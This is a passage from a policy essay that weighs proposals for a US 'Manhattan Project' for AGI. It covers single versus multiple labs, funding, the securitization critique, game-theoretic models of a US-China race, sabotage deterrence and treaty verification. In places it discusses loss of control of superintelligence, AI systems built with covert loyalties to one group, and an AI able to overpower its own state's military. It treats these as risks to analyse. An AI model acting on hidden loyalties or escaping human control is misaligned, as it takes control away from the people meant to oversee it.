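The idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategies (Martina and Tong, 2024).

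Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he said there were risks to confront along the way but he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. The commission therefore endorsed the goal without saying who would command the resulting AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, was similarly broad in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which proposed "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project.

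Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, examined much more closely how a project could succeed or fail. They run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Much of their evidence comes from unnamed people, and they redacted many passages, so outsiders can't check the claim.

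Harris and Harris also found that the government would have a hard time protecting a project. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to hide. One operator who toured a data center with them described a $20,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Fixing that weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but others would be harder to fix. A single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor servers and have privileged access to them. Harris and Harris fear that China could tamper with such parts before they reach an American data center. Several teams had looked into upgrading existing data centers to withstand attacks by a state and had provisionally concluded that it couldn't be done, so a project would have to build new ones.

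Harris and Harris share Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives but are more worried than he is about the government. They warn that a political appointee overseeing the project for four years could end up with more power than any leader in history. Security increases this risk because keeping secrets means involving very few people. They suggest borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, for example by requiring several people to approve a major decision. They also want direct conversations between overseers and researchers, legal protection for whistleblowers, and the power to halt development after a serious breach. These safeguards have to be in place before the AI is powerful enough for anyone to abuse.

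Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including some in government, thought the government would handle the day-to-day running of a national AGI project badly. Harris and Harris propose that a department, probably the Department of Energy, supervise the work and monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the labs do the research. This is close to the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects.

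### Does the state need to own a vital military technology?

One critic accepted Aschenbrenner's forecasts in July 2024 but denied that a Manhattan Project would follow from them. Electricity, steel and computing are indispensable to every modern army, but governments mostly buy them like other customers. A country can keep a bomber's design secret without making its power stations secret, because the secrets lie in the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are an exception to this pattern. If AGI is a general input that becomes a weapon only when the military adds its own data and tools, the government can protect those additions and leave the labs alone.

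This argument was stronger in 2024, when models needed a lot of extra software to do complicated tasks. The critic's example was Devin, a coding agent that solved 14% to 23% of problems on a software engineering test, compared with about 2% for GPT-4 alone. Models now do long tasks with much less help, and anyone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 would have something close to a finished weapon. That is a reason to guard the most dangerous models closely, but the state could do so without owning the labs.

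### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether the labs should be merged. They think it is very unclear whether one project would be better than several, but their best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

Hadshar and Davidson describe three dangers of a single project. It would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, which would make it easier to build in secret loyalties, where AI systems covertly serve one person or group. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, leaving fewer independent centers of power. Good rules could reduce all three dangers, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that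 rules would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. They consider competition a stronger check because a company has to keep up with its competitors to survive.

They partly agree with Aschenbrenner on security. They think a single project could probably protect its weights better, since it would have more money, government protection and fewer systems to defend. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack sooner and try harder. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. They conclude that centralizing is more likely to keep AGI from weaker states and criminals than from China. This weakens Aschenbrenner's first reason, since he worries most about theft by China.

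Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. They argue that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but that more than one can survive if AGI earns enough. They expect the government to be heavily involved, but say it could use contracts and partnerships with several companies. If one lab started to pull far ahead, the government could limit its lead without a merger by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

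The table compares these weaker kinds of control with a merged project on each of Aschenbrenner's four reasons.

| Arrangement | Security against states | Control over chief executives | Racing between American labs | Decisions in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State security help for several labs | Strong, if the state can protect them all | None | Unchanged | Left to companies |
| Official approval for large training runs | Little by itself | Some | Can impose a common pause | Depends on how fast officials act |
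| Defense contracts with several labs | Strong where contracts require it | Strong over military uses | Mostly unchanged | Shared |
| One merged project | Strong, but a bigger target | Strong, with power moved to the government | Ends it | One chain of command |

The first two arrangements together would meet most of the need for security and a common pause. The case for a merger therefore rests mainly on command of superintelligence and speed in a crisis, where putting all the power in one place is also most dangerous.

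### Who would pay

The need for government money is a weaker argument for The Project than it looked in 2024. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $130 billion in today's economy. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, which is around 2.3% of GDP and nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share. The comparison is rough because some of the companies' spending goes to other countries or to things unrelated to AI.

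Aschenbrenner told Patel that private companies could perhaps build a trillion-dollar cluster, but that it would be difficult and they would need the government to do it fast. So far investors have supplied the money without a national project.

The government would struggle to replace private investment in AI. Harris and Harris noted that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion in 2025, equal to almost 20% of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. Harris and Harris would let investors keep funding the AI itself in return for profits from any models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. They doubt Congress would pay for much more than that until AI was obviously a weapon, which they think would be too late to build a secure project.

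### What the government has done so far

The period in which Aschenbrenner expected The Project to begin only starts in December 2026, so his forecast can't have failed yet. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

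The choice of an intelligence chief to lead AI policy fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would get involved. But the force's job is to coordinate federal policy and consult companies and the public, not to build AGI. A few days earlier, Trump had said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord, under which, according to Fortune, the industry would effectively police itself. Aschenbrenner had expected voluntary agreements to draw the labs into a national effort, but this one leaves them in charge, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still sell competing models.

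Aschenbrenner could reply that the Manhattan Project started just as small. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up an advisory committee and gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research. The full effort started more than two years later. On a similar timeline, a task force in 2026 could still lead to a national project in 2028, but most task forces do not grow into anything that large. Labs merging, researchers moving to a secure site, or Congress appropriating money to build AGI would be better evidence that a national project is coming.

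The Pentagon has also shown that it can pressure a lab heavily without taking it over. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

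Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command favors the Pentagon in this dispute, because an elected government should decide how its military uses a weapon. Hadshar and Davidson's argument favors Anthropic, which could refuse and take the government to court because it was an independent company. In a merged project under government command, nobody outside the government could have done either.

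## Whether the argument feeds the arms race it warns of

Aschenbrenner presents strict security and The Project as responses to a race with China that will happen regardless of what anyone writes. In July 2024, Gideon Futerman posted *Against Aschenbrenner* on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Deogin (2024). He objected that the essays would help start that race.

### The securitization objection

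Futerman relies on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. They argue that something becomes a security issue only when somebody with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something, usually a state, and the audience agrees. People will then accept measures that normal politics would rule out, such as war or detention without trial. Futerman imagines a coal power station near a border, with smoke that kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station. If a missile fired from across the same border killed five people there, bombing the launch site would seem a natural response, although fewer people had died.

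People can also describe a danger as a threat to all of humanity, which the theory calls macrosecuritization. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten issues that people had tried to present to the great powers this way. He found that the attempts failed when governments came to see the issue mainly as a matter of national survival. After 1945, for example, many scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but the great powers feared losing an arms race more than they feared the bomb's threat to everyone, and the arms race followed. In contrast, scientists convinced governments that the hole in the ozone layer endangered everybody, and governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible.

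Futerman argues that Situational Awareness repeats the pattern behind the failures. By his count, it mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He mainly objects that Aschenbrenner is promoting the future he claims to predict. Futerman argues that a government will put a vast AGI project ahead of everything else only if it believes the nation's survival is at stake, and that Aschenbrenner is trying to persuade it of that. He thinks The Project probably wouldn't happen without such persuasion. AGI would then take longer to arrive, if it is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expects, and a pause would be easier to arrange.

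Futerman also doubts Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States would use a lead to make AI safer, because officials who had built a project around national survival would find it hard to slow down once they were ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials worried about a "missile gap" that did not exist.

### Does the framing cause the failure?

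Sears has only ten cases, and they overlap, with four concerning nuclear weapons and two concerning climate change. The AI case is still undecided. Sears also defines failure as a response too weak to remove the danger, so the link between failed macrosecuritization and bad outcomes is partly true by definition.

It is also unclear whether the language governments used caused these outcomes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer gave no country military power, and industry could replace them. Governments may have treated the atomic bomb as a national matter because it promised enormous power, in which case different language would have changed little. Biological weapons are better evidence for Futerman, because in 1972 states agreed to ban them. But armies had found them hard to use, and the Soviet Union kept making them in secret. If superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner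 expects, it has more in common with the atomic bomb than with the other two cases.

Stephen Clare raised this problem in the comments on Futerman's post. He said Futerman had treated the matter as a choice between narratives and had neglected incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it because each side would gain too much from breaking it. Futerman admitted he had missed that passage, but replied that whether a treaty is unstable depends on how states behave. He argued that states that mainly want to survive might well keep to an agreement, and that telling them agreements are hopeless could make agreements fail. He also conceded that his argument would not convince someone who thought cooperation was very difficult, AI was fairly easy to control, and an American lead would produce the best future.

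Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but wanted Futerman to show that treating AI as a national security issue was more dangerous overall than pursuing a treaty that might collapse. Another commenter thought Aschenbrenner had failed to rule out the alternatives but was probably right about the best course.

It is hard to tell how much influence Aschenbrenner's essays had. According to Futerman, Sears had already found governments treating AI as a route to national supremacy. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after the essays came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that they influenced it.

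### Why winning might be as dangerous as losing

Futerman developed the argument from incentives with Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race is extremely dangerous even for the country in the lead.

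A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the leader's data centers or chip factories. It would hold back only if it didn't understand what was coming, didn't know how close the leader was, or thought it could still win. But a rival that doesn't understand isn't racing, and a project this large would be hard to hide. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. Better security would stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

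Katzke and Futerman also think a decisive advantage makes losing control of the AI more likely. One country could get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI able to defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

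Whether two countries can avoid such a race depends on how much one gains by racing while the other holds back. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0.

If the other country holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. If racing alone is worth 3, choosing to race is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average, so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. If racing alone is worth 5, choosing to race is worth 1 + 4*p*, which is always more than 4*p*. In that case, both countries will race however much they trust each other, and each will end up with 1 instead of 4.

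| Payoff for racing alone | Trust needed for restraint to be better |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 33% |
| 3 | Above 50% |
| 3.5 | Above 67% |
| 4 or more | No amount is enough |

Game theorists call the last row a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone scores more than 4, and the other rows trust dilemmas. Katzke and Futerman class superintelligence as a trust dilemma because they think war, loss of control and the collapse of democracy make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. In their own example, mutual restraint scores 10 and racing alone scores 2, which lowers the required trust to about 11%. (Their table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and for restraint against a racer, but the text makes the intended order clear.) Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

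The results of these models depend on the payoffs they assume. A leader who wants to dominate other countries, or who is confident of controlling the AI, might put the value of racing alone at 5. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a country that cares only about survival would still race. An American government close to building superintelligence estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. If inspections could bring the second figure below 10%, the same government would hold back.

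### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the threat of sabotage to restrain countries even if they don't trust each other much. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control. The threatened country would start by spying, then secretly damage training runs. If that failed, it could use hackers to attack power or cooling systems, and finally hit data centers with missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

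They reject an American Manhattan Project because China could see a desert compound from space and attack it before it produced anything. Building the data center deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could still use hackers or insiders.

In the two-country example, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If success is worth 5 but a rival has a 40% chance of reducing that to zero, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and restraint becomes better once trust in the rival is above 50%. The example leaves out the chance that an attack on a data center starts a wider war.

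Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want much better security at the labs. They would protect model weights against well-funded terrorists and insiders who want to release them, which is roughly the purpose of RAND's SL3. They recommend limiting access to those who need it, vetting staff more thoroughly, and having intelligence agencies warn companies about threats. A person can therefore support Aschenbrenner's call for tighter security while opposing a national race.

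But they reject the level of security that Aschenbrenner wants. They consider protection against a superpower implausible, and think the attempt would drive away many of the Chinese researchers American labs depend on. They think it would also make sabotage more likely, because China could no longer see what was going on. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a project's code and report only whether it followed agreed rules. In the forum comments, Futerman thought, though he wasn't sure, that weak security might even make a pause more likely, because a country that can't keep its secrets gains less from racing.

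Other critics of racing think such attacks less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. They add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues think a strike would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

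### Aschenbrenner's offer to China

Aschenbrenner told Patel that a deal with China would be good but that an arms control agreement would not survive a close race. He drew a comparison with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. When two countries go from 60,000 warheads to 10,000, neither gains much by secretly building more, because each can still destroy the other. If both went to zero, a country that secretly built one bomb would upset the balance. He thinks an agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. A country that broke it and got three months ahead might win outright, so neither side could trust the other to keep it.

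Patel pointed out that data centers are easier to watch than warheads. Satellites can see them, they draw huge amounts of power, and they can't move, so a cruise missile could destroy one if its owner cheated. Aschenbrenner saw this vulnerability as another danger, because a country that was falling behind would be tempted to strike before the leader's superintelligence could design and build new defenses. He thought the United States might have to protect its data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had done to protect West Berlin, and he called this "a terrible option".

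Aschenbrenner's solution is to get so far ahead that both sides know the democracies will win. To do this, the United States would lock down its labs and build the largest data centers at home. America and its allies would then offer to share the benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to use it against China, if China accepted a limit on its computing power. He thinks China would accept because it would be losing, and that America would want a deal despite its lead because a breakneck race at the end could go badly wrong for both.

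Patel asked why China would wait for this offer instead of invading Taiwan or blowing up a data center in Arizona. Aschenbrenner's answer doesn't explain why it would. He again cited the threat of nuclear retaliation, but acknowledged that China might attack without leaving proof of who did it. He also said that an invasion of Taiwan would look appealing and that the late 2020s were already the most dangerous years for the island. He made the problem worse by saying that the United States should prepare a cyberweapon against China's AI project.

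The plan depends on China seeing that it is losing, but that is also when China has the most reason to attack. China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promises after becoming overwhelmingly powerful. When Patel raised this, Aschenbrenner said AI systems could help enforce the deal. They might, but China would have to trust systems that its rival was better at building. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would want a safety agreement once it was ahead, but that the Trump administration has shown little concern about keeping a superintelligence under control.

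Making the offer earlier would avoid some of these difficulties. Futerman cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviets would not stop building their own until the Americans gave theirs up. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither the United States nor China would have to give it up, and neither can be sure of winning the race. But even under an early agreement, both would face the temptation to cheat that Aschenbrenner describes.

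### Is China racing?

Futerman's charge is stronger if China isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, because American preparations could then push it into a race it hadn't joined. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China did not yet appear to be racing, at least in public. They wrote that secrecy and technology controls had not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at Cambridge, who describes the idea that China is racing America to superintelligence as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of those actors probably believe it, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

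China's published plans mostly support this reading. In August 2025 its government issued the "AI Plus" plan to use AI throughout industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption of applications such as AI agents by 2027. That October the Communist Party's leaders included the program in their proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026. Leading Chinese labs also give away the weights of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it thought such models would soon decide a war.

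Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. A secret state project would not appear in published plans. Aschenbrenner could also answer that he never claimed China was already fully committed. He expected its leaders to grasp the importance of superintelligence later and then react very quickly, as governments did with Covid. Present Chinese policy shows that there is still time to negotiate, but it is weak evidence of what China would do if its leaders changed their minds.

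American behavior doesn't fully fit a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that its survival depended on computing power would hardly do that. But Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Rendall and colleagues fear that China may eventually feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing.

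### What the two countries have agreed

At the end of 2026, no international agreement limits the capability of the AI systems a country may build. In 2023 China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but created no binding duties. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, a much smaller step than agreeing to inspections of its data centers.

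Any limit on superintelligence would need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors would have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying without learning secrets that would weaken its defenses. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers, which look different from most civilian ones. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that it was hard to tell computing for training from computing for customers, especially since reinforcement learning looks much like ordinary use. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so inspectors could not assume that a huge data center was breaking the rules.

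Verification may also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would defeat a treaty that relied on counting chips. They think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, because whoever reached superintelligence first would know more about controlling it. Strict secrecy would make even joint research harder, since labs would have to decide which safety methods they could share without helping a rival build more powerful AI.
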